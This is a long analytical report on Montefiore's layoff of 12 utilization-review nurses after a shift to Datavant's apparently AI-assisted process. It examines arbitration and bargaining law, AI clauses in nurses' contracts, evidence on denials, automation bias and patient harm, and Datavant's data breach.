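The nurses probably can't strike over the layoffs. The new contract runs through 2028, Gothamist reported, and contracts of this kind generally bar strikes while they are in force. Instead, a typical hospital grievance goes through these steps, though Montefiore's procedure may differ:

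1. The union files a written complaint within a deadline, and a manager answers it.
2. If the answer doesn't satisfy the union, the human resources department holds a meeting and gives a written decision.
3. The union demands arbitration, and the two sides choose an arbitrator.
4. The arbitrator hears witnesses, examines documents and issues a binding decision.

An employer can delay a grievance by rejecting arbitrators. At NewYork-Presbyterian's Brooklyn Methodist Hospital, NYSNA won new contract language to stop the hospital from doing this, which the union said had caused significant delays. By 8 December, nearly five months after the news of the first Montefiore grievance, no one had reported a ruling on either of the two filed there. This is not unusually slow, as these cases often take a year or more.

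A union can ask a court to freeze layoffs until an arbitrator rules. Courts rarely agree, because they usually think back pay can make up for a lost job.

If the union proves that Montefiore should have met with it, the arbitrator must choose a remedy. The mildest order would declare a breach and require the hospital to hold the meeting now, long after the department closed. A stronger order would also award the nurses pay for the time that proper discussions might have taken. The strongest would restore the 12 positions with back pay, at least until the hospital had met with the union in good faith. Arbitrators can give such orders, but many would hesitate to do so for a missed meeting, since the hospital might lawfully have made the same cuts afterwards.

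The sums involved differ enormously. Assume, for illustration, that each nurse earned $2,400 a week.

| Order | Calculation | Cost to the hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold the meeting now | No back pay | $0 |
| Two weeks' pay for each nurse | 12 × 2 × $2,400 | $57,600 |
| A year's pay for each nurse | 12 × 52 × $2,400 | $1,497,600 |

The real figures would be lower, because an arbitrator normally subtracts what the nurses earned in other jobs, including at Montefiore. A hospital that expected only the two cheaper orders would have little financial reason to hold the meeting.

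The usual remedy for the grievance about managers doing nurses' work is an order to stop and to pay the union's members for the work they lost. In another example with invented numbers, if managers had spent 30 hours a week on this work for the 21 weeks from 12 July to 6 December, at $60 an hour, Montefiore would owe $37,800. The arbitrator could also order Montefiore to return the work to nurses, which might reopen a few positions.

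An arbitrator could not use the AI clause to ban Datavant's software permanently, because arbitrators apply the contract and may not add to it. Courts generally uphold an award based on the contract, even if a judge would have read the contract differently. Payment can still be delayed. When an arbitrator awarded NewYork-Presbyterian's nurses about $400,000 for understaffing, the hospital appealed and refused to pay in the meantime, according to Schreiber.

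### The federal duty to bargain

Montefiore may have had to discuss the layoffs with the union even without the AI clause. Under the National Labor Relations Act, a private employer must bargain with its employees' union over pay, hours and working conditions. The Supreme Court has twice considered how far this duty applies to decisions that end jobs.

In *Fibreboard* (1964), a manufacturer dismissed its maintenance workers and hired a contractor to do the same work in the same plant. The Supreme Court ruled that the company should have bargained first, and upheld an order to reinstate the workers with back pay. The company had kept its basic business the same and replaced one group of workers with another, largely to save on labor costs, which bargaining could address.

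*First National Maintenance* (1981) involved a cleaning company that stopped serving a nursing home in Brooklyn and dismissed the employees working there. The Supreme Court ruled that the company did not have to bargain over its decision to close that part of its business, but had to bargain over the effects on the workers, such as severance pay, "in a meaningful manner and at a meaningful time". The Court expressly left open how the law should treat automation.

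If Datavant's clerks took over the nurses' work, the case looks much like *Fibreboard*. If software took it over, Montefiore has a better argument that it simply bought new equipment. Justice Stewart's separate opinion in *Fibreboard* gave investment in labor-saving machinery as an example of a decision that employers need not bargain over. So the defense that a contractor's employees do the work is strong against the AI clause but weak under federal law.

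| Who does the work now | Does the AI clause apply? | Did Montefiore have to bargain over the decision? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | Probably | Unsettled |
| Datavant's clerks | Probably not | Probably, unless the contract waived it |
| Montefiore's managers | No | Probably, unless the contract waived it |

The last row has a precedent in *Regal Cinemas* (2001), in which the labor board ruled that a cinema chain should have bargained before it ended its projectionists' jobs and gave the work to managers. The duty to bargain over effects would apply in all three rows.

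A union can agree in a contract to give up its right to bargain over certain decisions, for example by letting management subcontract work as it sees fit. The labor board has changed its test for such waivers twice in recent years. In *MV Transportation* (2019), it adopted a test that favors employers, under which the employer's action only had to fall within the scope of the contract's language. In *Endurance Environmental Solutions* (December 2024), it returned to an older, stricter test, under which a waiver must be "clear and unmistakable".

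If Montefiore's contract gave management a general right to run its operations efficiently, the stricter test would almost certainly not treat that as waiving the union's right to bargain over subcontracting, but the 2019 test might. The federal appeals court in Washington, where employers can challenge the board's decisions, also prefers the approach that is easier on employers. The hospital could claim that the AI clause settles what the two sides must discuss when AI eliminates jobs, but a promise to meet about AI is hardly a clear waiver of the right to bargain about contractors.

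To enforce the federal duty, the union would have to file a charge with the board within six months. Counting from the letters of 28 May, the deadline for a charge about the layoffs was in late November. The public reports mention grievances but no such charge. The board often leaves disputes like this to arbitration. NLRB's *Montefiore Medical Center* (2026) lists a charge that NYSNA brought against the hospital in January, but the union had withdrawn it by 19 February, before the layoffs.

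### How other nurses' contracts deal with AI

NewYork-Presbyterian's contract gives nurses roughly the same protection as Montefiore's. Nurses there may use clinical judgment instead of following an AI recommendation, and the hospital has to discuss any job losses that AI directly causes. If NewYork-Presbyterian had replaced its utilization reviewers through Datavant, the union would have faced the same argument about whether the system was AI, and probably a harder one about whether it had directly caused the job losses.

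Nurses at Mission Hospital in Asheville, North Carolina, won a much stronger right in 2024. Their contract bars the hospital from using AI without the union's approval, according to the national union's description in Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts*. At Montefiore, a rule like this would have given the union a veto before any nurse lost a job, without anyone having to prove what caused the layoffs. The parties could still have argued about whether the system was AI. The contract may also contain exceptions that the union's short description leaves out.

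Other hospitals have agreed to more than a meeting about AI but less than a veto over it. Pat Kane, NYSNA's executive director, wrote that nurses at South Shore University Hospital had won the right to review AI before the hospital introduces it, a first for nurses' contracts in New York State. Mount Sinai Hospital agreed in February to tell the union in advance about any new technology that affects nursing practice, according to a union fact sheet that Gothamist saw.

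| Hospital | When its duty begins | What it has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Montefiore | AI reduces staffing or undermines care | Meet the union about ways to avoid this |
| NewYork-Presbyterian | AI directly reduces the number of employees | Meet the union about ways to avoid this |
| Mount Sinai | It plans new technology that affects nursing practice | Notify the union first |
| South Shore | It plans to introduce AI | Let nurses review the AI first |
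| Mission | It plans to use AI | Get the union's approval |

Mount Sinai's promise to give notice, as described, covers new technology in general, so the hospital couldn't avoid it by saying that it didn't know whether a vendor used AI. Notice alone wouldn't stop the hospital from using the technology. But for the 12 nurses at Montefiore, early notice of any new technology might have been more useful than a stronger-sounding right that depends on proving the technology is AI.

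1199SEIU's *Kaleida Health Master Negotiations 2025 Proposal* (2025), written for a hospital system in Buffalo, addresses the hospital's ignorance more directly. It would require the employer to give notice of major new technology and let the unions talk to staff who understand it. This was an opening proposal, so the final contract may differ.

A union agreement can also leave decisions about AI to the employer. Harvard's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lets the university use AI "in its sole discretion" and allows the union to raise concerns in a committee. That agreement does not cover nurses, but Montefiore's clause looks fairly good next to it. Nurses elsewhere are still bargaining for protections. Those at Allegheny General Hospital won their first AI safeguards in the fall, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as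 use of the technology soars* (2026).

### Whether the clause protects anyone

The World Socialist Web Site argues that the layoffs prove the contract contains "no meaningful measures" against AI. The International Committee of the Fourth International, a Trotskyist organization, publishes the site. The site regards union leaders as an obstacle to workers and wants health workers to form committees independent of the unions and the two main political parties. It had called the February settlements a sellout months before anyone reported the layoffs, so it was likely to see the layoffs as a betrayal by the union.

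But the site read the text well. In February, Schreiber wrote there that NewYork-Presbyterian's clause offered discussions "but no concrete job protections". That also fairly describes the language Hughes later quoted from Montefiore's contract. NYSNA, by contrast, announced that its new contracts "safeguard against artificial intelligence", which could easily have led a nurse to expect more than discussions.

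The union argues that Montefiore broke the contract, and Kalathil called the layoffs "a violation of the contract that we recently won by going on strike". This is a reasonable reply to the claim that the layoffs prove the clause worthless, because employers sometimes break strong contracts too. It is less convincing as a defense of the clause, because the 12 nurses could still have lost their jobs on 12 July even if Montefiore had followed it fully.

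The World Socialist Web Site goes too far in dismissing the clause altogether. The clause gives the union a route to an arbitrator and a reason to demand documents from the hospital, and the separate provision on clinical judgment may matter to many more nurses than these 12. The nurses had been on strike for a month in the middle of winter, and pushing for a stronger clause with a veto over AI might have meant a longer strike or less progress on staffing, their priority.

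How much the clause helps the 12 nurses depends mostly on what an arbitrator orders. An order restoring their jobs would make other hospitals careful to meet the union first. If the arbitrator only orders Montefiore to hold the meeting it missed, the World Socialist Web Site will have been right about almost everything that mattered to the nurses.

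## Whether the change endangers patients

NYSNA warns that if AI replaces nurses' judgment, "complicated cases may be dropped", and patients could have a diagnosis missed or an operation never approved by their insurer. This could happen to a small number of patients, but the 12 nurses probably didn't handle requests for surgery. Neither side has produced figures from Montefiore to confirm or refute the warning.

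For the union to be right, all of these have to be true:

- Nurses' judgment improves the evidence that insurers receive.
- The new process does worse on complicated cases.
- Insurers deny more care when the evidence is worse.
- Those denials hurt patients as well as the hospital's income.
- Nobody catches the mistakes in time.

### Which decisions the 12 nurses handled

An insurer's refusal harms patients most when it comes before care. Most patients can't afford to pay for a planned operation or scan themselves, so if the insurer won't cover it, they wait for an appeal or go without. Both of the union's examples, the missed diagnosis and the surgery, involve prior authorization.

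Concurrent review takes place while the patient is in the hospital. Doctors don't stop an antibiotic because an insurer has refused to pay for a day of the stay. The hospital's contract with the insurer usually stops it from billing the patient for days the insurer considers unnecessary, so the hospital takes most of the loss. But the hospital might send a patient home a day too early because the insurer won't pay for the bed. A patient may also owe more if the insurer reclassifies the stay as observation, which counts as outpatient care, since many plans charge differently for that.

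Patients often need prior authorization to move from the hospital to a rehabilitation unit or nursing home. If the request is weak, they may be stuck in the hospital or sent home without therapy.

Montefiore's job advertisements are the best evidence of what the 12 nurses did. An undated one, *CARE TRANSITIONS CLINIC COORDI*, lists their job title and union. The nurse would "complete concurrent and/or retrospective reviews" (retrospective reviews take place after the patient has left) and submit them electronically to health plans. The advertisement calls for five years of recent hospital or case management experience and doesn't mention prior authorization. The job was at an office in Yonkers, while the 12 covered three campuses in the Bronx, so it may not have been quite the same job, although reviewers who use electronic charts can work from any location.

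Another Montefiore advertisement with the same title, *CARE TRANSITIONS CLINIC COORDINATOR*, describes a different job in the Bronx, where the nurse handles patients' moves out of the hospital, including discharge appeals. The laid-off nurses' accounts of reading charts and sending clinical information to insurers sound much more like the Yonkers job, though some of the 12 may have done a bit of both.

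| When the insurer refuses | What the patient can lose | Did the 12 handle it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before a planned operation or scan | The care itself, or time | Little sign of it |
| During a hospital stay | A safe length of stay, or money | Very probably |
| Before a move to rehabilitation or a nursing home | Part of the recovery | Possibly |
| After the patient has gone home | Usually nothing, since the hospital bears the loss | Very probably |

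At most hospitals, the surgeon's office or a separate team asks for approval of planned operations. Medicare Advantage insurers commonly require prior authorization for inpatient stays too (KFF, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, 2026), so a nurse who defends a planned admission may in effect be defending the operation. Still, the union picked the most frightening kind of denial, which is also the kind these nurses were least likely to handle.

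### Whether nurses improve the evidence

Insurers often reverse their denials on appeal. In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their providers appealed about 470,000 of those denials (11.5%) and left the other 3.6 million unchallenged. About 380,000 of the appeals (80.7%) succeeded at least in part, so appeals wholly or partly reversed roughly 9% of all denials.

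KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) also compiles figures for 2025 from the largest insurers. The figures exclude prescription drugs.

| Type of coverage | Standard requests denied | Urgent requests denied | Appealed standard denials overturned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 10% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 12% | 47% |
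| Federally run Affordable Care Act marketplace | 18% | 16% | 43% |

The last row matters least for the Bronx because New York runs its own marketplace. Part of the rise in Medicare Advantage's denial rate from 7.7% to 12% comes from a change in how KFF calculated the average. KFF weighted the 2025 figures by insurers' enrollment, which gives insurers with fewer requests per member more influence than counting requests does. In 2024, those insurers tended to deny a larger share of requests. Some of the rise may be real, because UnitedHealth's denial rate went from 12.8% of all requests to 17% of standard ones.

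High success rates on appeal fit the union's argument. KFF's two possible explanations for them are that the insurer should have approved the request in the first place, or that the request lacked the documents to justify it. In the second case, a more complete first submission would have prevented the denial, and preparing those submissions was the 12 nurses' job.

But these statistics can't show how much nurses contribute. Hospitals presumably appeal the cases they expect to win, so the cases they don't appeal are probably weaker on average. The published rates also combine hospital stays with wheelchairs, scans and other things that need approval. They don't show who prepared the requests, so a hospital that had clerks send its first submissions and nurses write its appeals could have the same rates as one that used nurses for both.

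Nurses very likely improve at least some submissions, but it is unclear how often, and the size of the danger depends on that.

### Whether the new process does worse on complicated cases

Ajita Mathew expressed the nurses' fear when she told the Bronx Times that complicated cases "are the ones the machine will get wrong". Whether she is right depends on what makes the choices at Montefiore, which is still unknown.

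Mathew is probably right if a clerk picks the same few documents every time, because the page that decides an unusual case isn't among them.

If a language model reads the chart, the risk to patients is less clear. Williams and colleagues (2025) tested a closely related task in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*. They took 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco, and had a language model write a discharge summary for each from the patient's notes. Twenty-two doctors compared these with physicians' summaries without knowing which was which. They rated the two about equally for overall quality, but the model's summaries were less complete and averaged 2.91 errors each, against 1.82 for the physicians'.

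Omissions are a bad sign for utilization review, where one missing oxygen reading can decide a case. But review is an easier task for software than writing a discharge summary, because a reviewer looks for evidence on a short list of criteria, while a summary has to cover everything that matters about a stay. The patients in that study stayed only three to six days, so it didn't include the longest charts. The model it tested dates from 2024 at the latest, and models have improved so much since then that a current one would probably make fewer errors.

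Software may even be better than a tired nurse at finding a buried fact. Stanford's hospitals use ChatEHR, a tool that lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that a Stanford physician credited the tool with finding critical information deep in a cancer patient's records, which helped a team that included six pathologists reach a diagnosis. This is one success reported by a satisfied user, but it involves the kind of task the union says requires a nurse.

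Much of the evidence against AI in hospitals concerns bedside care. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, told the magazine that models never have all the information a clinician has, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. His argument is a good one for bedside care but much weaker for utilization review, because review nurses and insurers also work mainly from the record. A review nurse's remaining advantage over a model is that she can phone the ward to ask about a patient.

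A hospital should nonetheless be wary of a vendor's claims about how well its product works. Many American hospitals adopted a model from the records company Epic that was supposed to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Later evaluations found it substantially less accurate than Epic had claimed. Epic replies that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes with the model, and that a second version performs better.

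Joe-Ann Fergus of the Massachusetts Nurses Association also told Prism she worries that hospitals will buy cheap AI that doesn't suit a diverse population and makes existing disparities worse. In utilization review, software could do this even if it had no racial bias. Patients who get care at several unconnected clinics, or who speak to doctors through an interpreter, may have less complete or less organized records. Software that depends on tidy records would serve these patients worse, as would a hurried clerk. The nurses say many of their Bronx patients have complicated needs.

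### The case for the change

Most utilization review is routine, and a faster system could help patients with routine cases. If the hospital sends evidence on the day an insurer asks for it, the insurer can approve a transfer to a nursing home sooner. An automated system can also work in the evening, or on a Sunday when an insurer's deadline falls then.

Many denials have little to do with clinical judgment. The software company Inovalon found that 78% of claim denials stem from "front-end workflows", the administrative steps early in the process, and that 93% of providers still manage prior authorizations manually (Pennic, 2026, *Inovalon Research Identifies Preventable Drivers of Claim Denials and Prior Authorization Delays*). Inovalon sells software to health care organizations, so it benefits if hospitals believe their paperwork is the problem. But even if the true share of denials is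 half as large, better paperwork would prevent many of them.

Nurses also make mistakes and disagree with one another. One might mention a patient's weight gain to an insurer when another would leave it out, and both read less carefully at the end of a long shift. People who work for insurers overlook things too. In 2022 the Inspector General of the federal health department examined 250 payments that Medicare Advantage insurers had refused, and found that 18% met the rules for payment. Most of those mistaken refusals came from people missing something, such as a document in the file, or from errors in the insurers' computer systems.

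A change that speeds up the work can also lead to worse judgments. The example below uses invented numbers for 1,000 hospital stays, 100 of them complicated. The assumption is that the new process sends fewer late or incomplete packets but misses more of the unusual facts.

| | With the nurses | With the new process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denials in 900 routine cases | 27 | 9 |
| Denials in 100 complicated cases | 20 | 30 |
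| All denials | 47 | 39 |

An overall denial rate, the figure a hospital is most likely to publish, wouldn't settle the argument between Montefiore and the union. Denials could fall by 17% overall and still rise by half among the patients the union is worried about.

### How insurers respond

A poor submission matters only if the insurer would have approved a better one. Often it would, but insurers also refuse well-documented requests. The Inspector General's 2022 report also examined 250 refusals of prior authorization from one week in June 2019 and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. In some of those, the insurer said documents were missing when the file already held enough to approve the care. A careful submission by a nurse would not have prevented those refusals, though an experienced nurse might have challenged them afterwards.

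Most insurers in the survey cited in KFF's brief on regulation already use AI. Raza, Gerke and colleagues (2026), in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, note that AI can speed up reviews and so get patients treated sooner. They also describe reports that insurers' algorithms have wrongly denied care that clinicians considered necessary, but say other denials may be justified because they cut spending on low-value care. They add that reports of AI-assisted "blanket denials" have grown in recent years, particularly in Medicare Advantage, and that some important hospitals and doctors have left insurers' networks.

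Patients have sued health insurers, alleging that they used AI to deny care. *AI-Generated Denials* (Ziegler, 2026) discusses a case against UnitedHealth Group and two of its subsidiaries, in which a patient named Clemens owed more than $16,000 for care that her insurer would not cover. Plaintiffs in a similar suit in Kentucky accuse Humana of using AI "to summarily deny elderly patients care", and Cigna faces another in California. These are accusations from complaints, which present only the patients' side.

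In a 2025 survey by the American Medical Association, 60% of physicians said they were concerned that AI was increasing denials of prior authorization or would do so, according to the World Socialist Web Site. The result suggests that doctors distrust the process, but it is poor evidence that AI has raised the denial rate, because doctors usually can't see whether software played any part in a refusal.

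In January 2026, Medicare also began a trial of AI for prior authorization in six states, covering services it considers prone to fraud or waste, such as skin substitutes for chronic wounds. New York isn't one of the six, and the trial doesn't cover ordinary hospital stays.

If both hospitals and insurers use automation, a packet could go from a hospital's software to an insurer's without anyone reading it. This would be fine and quick for a straightforward case. In a complicated case, the hospital's program might leave out the unusual fact, and nothing in the packet would prompt the insurer's program to look for it. New York requires a clinician to make the final denial, but that gives only some protection because the clinician sees the same packet.

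Insurers' automation also makes it harder to blame Montefiore's change for any later increase in denials. If a large insurer made its software stricter in the autumn of 2026, Montefiore's denials would rise even if all 12 nurses had kept their jobs.

### When a denial hurts the patient

The strongest evidence of harm concerns prior authorization. In a December 2024 American Medical Association survey of 1,000 physicians, 29% said prior authorization had led to a serious adverse event for one of their patients. In a July 2025 KFF poll, 24% of insured adults said their insurer had delayed a service, treatment or medication in the past two years.

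Both figures rely on people's own judgment of cause and effect, and the association campaigns against prior authorization. The physicians' figure also counts doctors who had ever seen such an event, so it can't give a rate per patient or per denial. Still, delays in needed care very likely do harm sometimes.

The median response time for a standard request in 2025 was about a day in all three markets that KFF examined, compared with federal limits of 14 or 15 days. The median doesn't show the longest waits, though, and a patient whose request is delayed in an appeal can wait far longer.

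In the 12 nurses' field, harm seems most likely in care after a hospital stay. Ross and Herman, reporters for the health news site STAT, found that Medicare Advantage insurers were using algorithms to predict when they could plausibly stop paying for an older patient's treatment. One woman had to spend her life savings and enroll in Medicaid while she fought a denial. By the end, she had recovered just enough to put on her shoes, and her arm was still in a sling. Her insurer caused the trouble, not a hospital's paperwork, but the case shows how much a patient can lose when payment stops partway through recovery.

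For an ordinary hospital stay, the harm is mostly financial and falls mostly on the hospital. That loss can still hurt patients, since a hospital with less money may hire fewer ward nurses. But patients could benefit in the same way if Montefiore saves money on utilization review, so this indirect effect doesn't clearly support the union's case.

### Who might catch the mistake

If a packet is bad, the treating doctor can still call the insurer, and the hospital can appeal. Montefiore also has other nurses who know how to prepare appeals. Another of its advertisements, *CHRONIC CARE NURSE COORDI*, describes a registered nurse who "prepares clinical appeals for third party denials", but it doesn't show how many such nurses there are or whether they have time to take on the 12 nurses' cases.

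The Rupture Brief reported that the nurses suspect managers are correcting the packets. If so, that would be good for patients, because a manager who corrects packets is at least reading them. If the managers are former utilization review nurses, they may be supplying most of the judgment lost in the layoff, though the work of 12 people is a lot to add to their other duties.

Shuler's proposal to keep a licensed nurse on the final review is sensible, but people who check a computer's work tend to accept it, which is called automation bias. Cuffari (2026), in *US Nursing Strikes Highlight Systemic Challenges*, warns that this bias can erode clinicians' awareness of how a patient's condition is changing, and that checking AI's output adds to nurses' work when the software was supposed to reduce it.

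Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) pooled earlier studies in *Automation bias* and found that people were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision when a computer gave them wrong advice than when they had no advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced also did worse with wrong suggestions, falling from 82% to 46%.

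Those were radiologists looking at images, and nobody knows whether nurses checking a packet of records would do better. They might do worse, because a radiologist can see a wrong rating on the screen and disagree with it, but a nurse who reads only the packet has no sign that a page is missing and would probably approve it. To catch the omission, she would have to open the chart herself, preferably before looking at what the software chose, which would take up much of the time saved.

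Nurses sometimes overrule software. Scientific American reported that Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, refused to give a woman intravenous fluids after a sepsis alert because she had a dialysis catheter and her kidneys couldn't cope with the extra fluid. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered a different treatment. But unlike someone checking the fortieth packet of the day, Hart had the patient in front of him and a colleague's order to object to.

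#### A rough estimate

The number of patients affected shrinks at each step. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Montefiore reviews 10,000 stays a year and 1,000 of them are complicated. The new process loses 100 of those that the nurses would have won. Doctors' calls and appeals win back 40. Of the remaining 60, one in ten ends with a patient going home too early or facing a large bill. Six patients a year would then be harmed, and in the other 54 cases only the hospital would lose.

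Each of these guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of three, so the total could be close to zero or well over 50. Six cases in a year would be serious for the people affected, but nobody would notice them in the hospital's general statistics.

Montefiore's interest in getting paid wouldn't protect these patients either. In the earlier invented example, the hospital receives $7,800 less for observation than for an inpatient stay. If each lost case costs it that much, 60 cases cost $468,000. The Yonkers advertisement offers $62.69 an hour, so 12 full-time nurses cost at least $1.56 million a year in wages. Even without any gain on routine cases, the hospital saves money if the replacement costs less than about $1.1 million a year.

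### What the AI Now Institute found

In *AI Comes for Nursing*, their November 2026 report for the AI Now Institute, Wells and Park conclude that hospitals are bringing in AI in a "rapid, haphazard, and seemingly covert" way, with significant risks for workers and patients. They held focus groups with nurses, reviewed industry and news sources, and used workshop comments to refine an inventory of the tools a nurse uses in a typical day. They then looked closely at a scheduling system, a patient-monitoring device and Epic's charting software.

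This method is good for finding problems that a vendor would not mention. Nurses said, for instance, that hospitals expect them to work with untested tools without explaining who is responsible when a tool makes an error. At Montefiore, it is also unclear whether Datavant or the hospital is responsible if a packet leaves out the page that would have won a case.

Focus groups can't show how often anything happens, and none of the three detailed cases is about utilization review. Wells and Park also left out older scoring tools that follow fixed rules set by experts. If Datavant's system at Montefiore works by fixed rules, it might not count as AI in their inventory.

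The AI Now Institute also campaigns on AI in health care. Its *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio* argues that the rules for this technology are insufficient and the standards for testing it are too vague. Wells took a similar message to a union audience, urging health workers to scrutinize the AI in their workplaces, according to *Healthcare workers must be vigilant about how AI is used* from AFT, a teachers' union that also represents nurses. People who were looking for harm therefore chose which of the nurses' accounts to present, though that doesn't make the accounts untrue.

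McKinsey, which advises hospitals on adopting such tools, gives a more favorable account. Its *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* reports on a survey of more than 500 American nurses, nearly 65% of whom were using more AI tools than a year earlier. The nurses expressed strong belief in AI's potential, though McKinsey concedes that AI has so far left the fundamentals of care largely unchanged. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a nurse can believe in AI's potential and still dislike the tool her hospital bought.

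The AI Now report is a reason to ask how Montefiore tested its new process, but it adds very little to the evidence that the process is dangerous.

### A test of the warning

Neither Montefiore nor the union has cited figures on denials, appeals or patients' outcomes from before and after the change. The hospital must have most of these figures, because it needs to know which bills insurers have refused to pay.

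A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading because the strike and its backlog distort the figures for early 2026, and the nurses then used Datavant's tool themselves until July. Comparing June with August would measure the effect of losing the nurses but not of introducing the tool, and comparing January with August would mostly measure the effect of the strike.

A better design would use three periods:

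| Period | Who prepared the evidence | Compare with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August to December 2025 | Nurses without the tool | The baseline |
| April to June 2026 | Nurses with the tool | April to June 2025 |
| August to December 2026 | The new process without the 12 nurses | August to December 2025 |

Comparing the same months of different years removes most of the effect of the flu season. If the tool itself is the problem, results should get worse from the spring. If the problem is the loss of the nurses' judgment, results should get worse only from July.

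The test also requires a comparison with another New York hospital that deals with the same insurers and kept its reviewers. Suppose the denial rate rose from 10% to 13% at Montefiore and from 10% to 12% at the other hospital. Insurers' behavior would then explain about two percentage points of Montefiore's increase, and Montefiore's change would explain at most about one.

Several outcomes would be worth counting:

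- first denials, separated into those for missing or late information and those on medical grounds;
- the share of denials that the hospital appeals, and how many it wins;
- days that patients spend waiting for an approved transfer;
- discharges within a day of a denial, and how many of those patients return within 30 days;
- bills to patients that follow a denial.

Someone would have to sort the cases into routine and complicated using a rule set in advance, such as one based on how many serious conditions the patient had on admission. Otherwise either side could call a case complicated after seeing how it turned out.

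The test is feasible for denials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the denial rate from 10% to 12%, at the usual standard of statistical significance, the hospital would need about 3,800 stays in each period. For a rise from 20% to 25% among complicated cases, it would need about 1,100. A large hospital could plausibly reach both numbers in a few months. Harm to patients is much harder to detect. Six extra cases in 10,000 would be indistinguishable from ordinary year-to-year variation, so someone would have to read the charts of patients who went home soon after a denial.

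Montefiore could also run a check without waiting for appeals to finish. It could draw 200 complicated stays from before the change and 200 from after it, and give the charts and packets to experienced reviewers without telling them which period each came from. The reviewers would read the chart first, write down the facts that best support the stay, and then see whether the packet included them. If the newer packets left out far more of those facts, that would be solid evidence for the union's worry about complicated cases, whether or not the software is AI.

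UC Davis Health in California ran a trial like this for about a year, using a wearable monitor called BioButton alongside its existing equipment, Scientific American reported. It decided against the monitor because the alerts offered no clear advantage, according to the magazine. Montefiore had a similar opportunity between February and July, when 12 experienced nurses were using the new tool every day and could have recorded each error it made.

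## What happens to patients' records

NYSNA objects to Datavant's access to patients' records as well as to the loss of the jobs. In a subheading of its July press release, the union said the layoff plan would hand private records to a "Palantir-Connected Company". The union is right that Datavant has had a data breach and works on some of the same projects as Palantir. But nobody has published evidence that Montefiore's records reach Palantir through Datavant, and most of the risks would be similar with another contractor.

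### What a hospital may share

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the main federal law on the privacy of medical records. Its rules let a hospital use and disclose records for treatment, payment and its own operations without the patient's consent. Utilization review counts as a payment activity, so the 12 nurses didn't need consent to send a patient's clinical information to an insurer.

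A hospital can also hire a contractor to do this work and give it the records it needs. HIPAA calls the contractor a business associate. The hospital must have a business associate agreement with it, which has to:

- set out what the contractor may do with the records, and forbid any other use unless the law requires it;
- require security measures, and reports to the hospital of any breach;
- hold subcontractors to the same limits; and
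- make the contractor return or destroy the records when the contract ends, if that is feasible.

Montefiore Health System's *HIPAA Notice of Privacy Practices* describes how the hospital may use and disclose patients' information, but Montefiore has not published its agreement with Datavant.

Insurers were already receiving patients' records, but Datavant may see more of them than insurers do. An insurer gets only the pages the hospital sends, which HIPAA limits to the minimum necessary. Whoever picks those pages has to open the chart, which may contain years of visits, a psychiatric history and details about relatives. In the invented pneumonia case, the insurer might receive four documents, while a Datavant clerk looking for them could see the whole chart. If a Montefiore employee picks the pages and Datavant's software only delivers them, Datavant may see little more than the insurer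 does.

Datavant may also make its own copies. According to *Information About Your Medical Record Request* (2025), Datavant's notice for patients of the St. Louis hospital system BJC, a Datavant representative "digitally captures" the requested information from the hospital's record and sends it to the company's processing center, which packages and delivers it. If the service at Montefiore works the same way, every packet passes through an extra computer system, and more people probably handle it.

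The nurses were already using Datavant's tool before the layoffs, so keeping all 12 would not by itself have kept patients' records from the company.

### The 2024 email breach

Datavant agreed to pay $900,000 to settle a lawsuit over a data breach, according to the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) and TechSpot. The Bronx Times incorrectly reported the sum as $900 million. The settlement covers 58,309 people, so the fund comes to about $15 each before lawyers' fees.

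The defendant was Ciox Health, the records business that trades as Datavant Group. On 8 May 2024 an attacker got into a company email account and had access until the next day. The HIPAA Journal's *Datavant Group to Pay $900,000 to Settle Class Action Data Breach Lawsuit* reports that an employee had replied to a phishing email. Files in the account held names, dates of birth, addresses, Social Security numbers, financial account details, driver's license and passport information, and health information. The attacker may have seen all of this without breaking into any hospital's record system.

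The number of people affected is uncertain. Ciox's lawyers gave the State of Maine a nationwide total of 10,639. The settlement covers 58,309 people, and the federal health department's list of breaches shows 320,702, according to The HIPAA Journal. Companies often file an early count and revise it later, which may explain the lowest figure. It is also unclear whether any of these people were Montefiore's patients.

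Datavant began notifying people around 6 December 2024. The settlement agreement dates its discovery of the attack to 9 May, nearly seven months earlier, but the Maine filing dates it to 8 August, exactly 120 days before the notices. HIPAA gives a contractor at most 60 days from discovering a breach to tell the hospital, which then generally has at most 60 more to tell patients. The notices therefore just met the outer limit if Datavant discovered the attack in August, but were three months late if it discovered it in May.

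The lawsuit accused Datavant of negligence. The company denies wrongdoing, and the settlement is not an admission of it. Class members could claim up to $5,000 for documented losses or take a cash payment whose size depended on the number of claims. According to *Jackson v. Ciox Health, LLC d/b/a Datavant Group* (2026), the settlement's official website, the court in Arizona approved the settlement after a hearing on 22 September 2026.

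The breach is a good reason for Montefiore to ask whether Datavant's staff still keep patients' files in their email. It is weaker evidence that Datavant is less secure than its competitors, because a phishing email could succeed at almost any company.

### The "two partnerships" with Palantir

NYSNA said in a press release that Datavant "has two partnerships with Palantir" but didn't name them. The Bronx Times could not confirm a direct connection between the companies, and Montefiore denies that its program is connected to Palantir. The union probably meant two research projects, backed by the US National Institutes of Health, that both companies work on.

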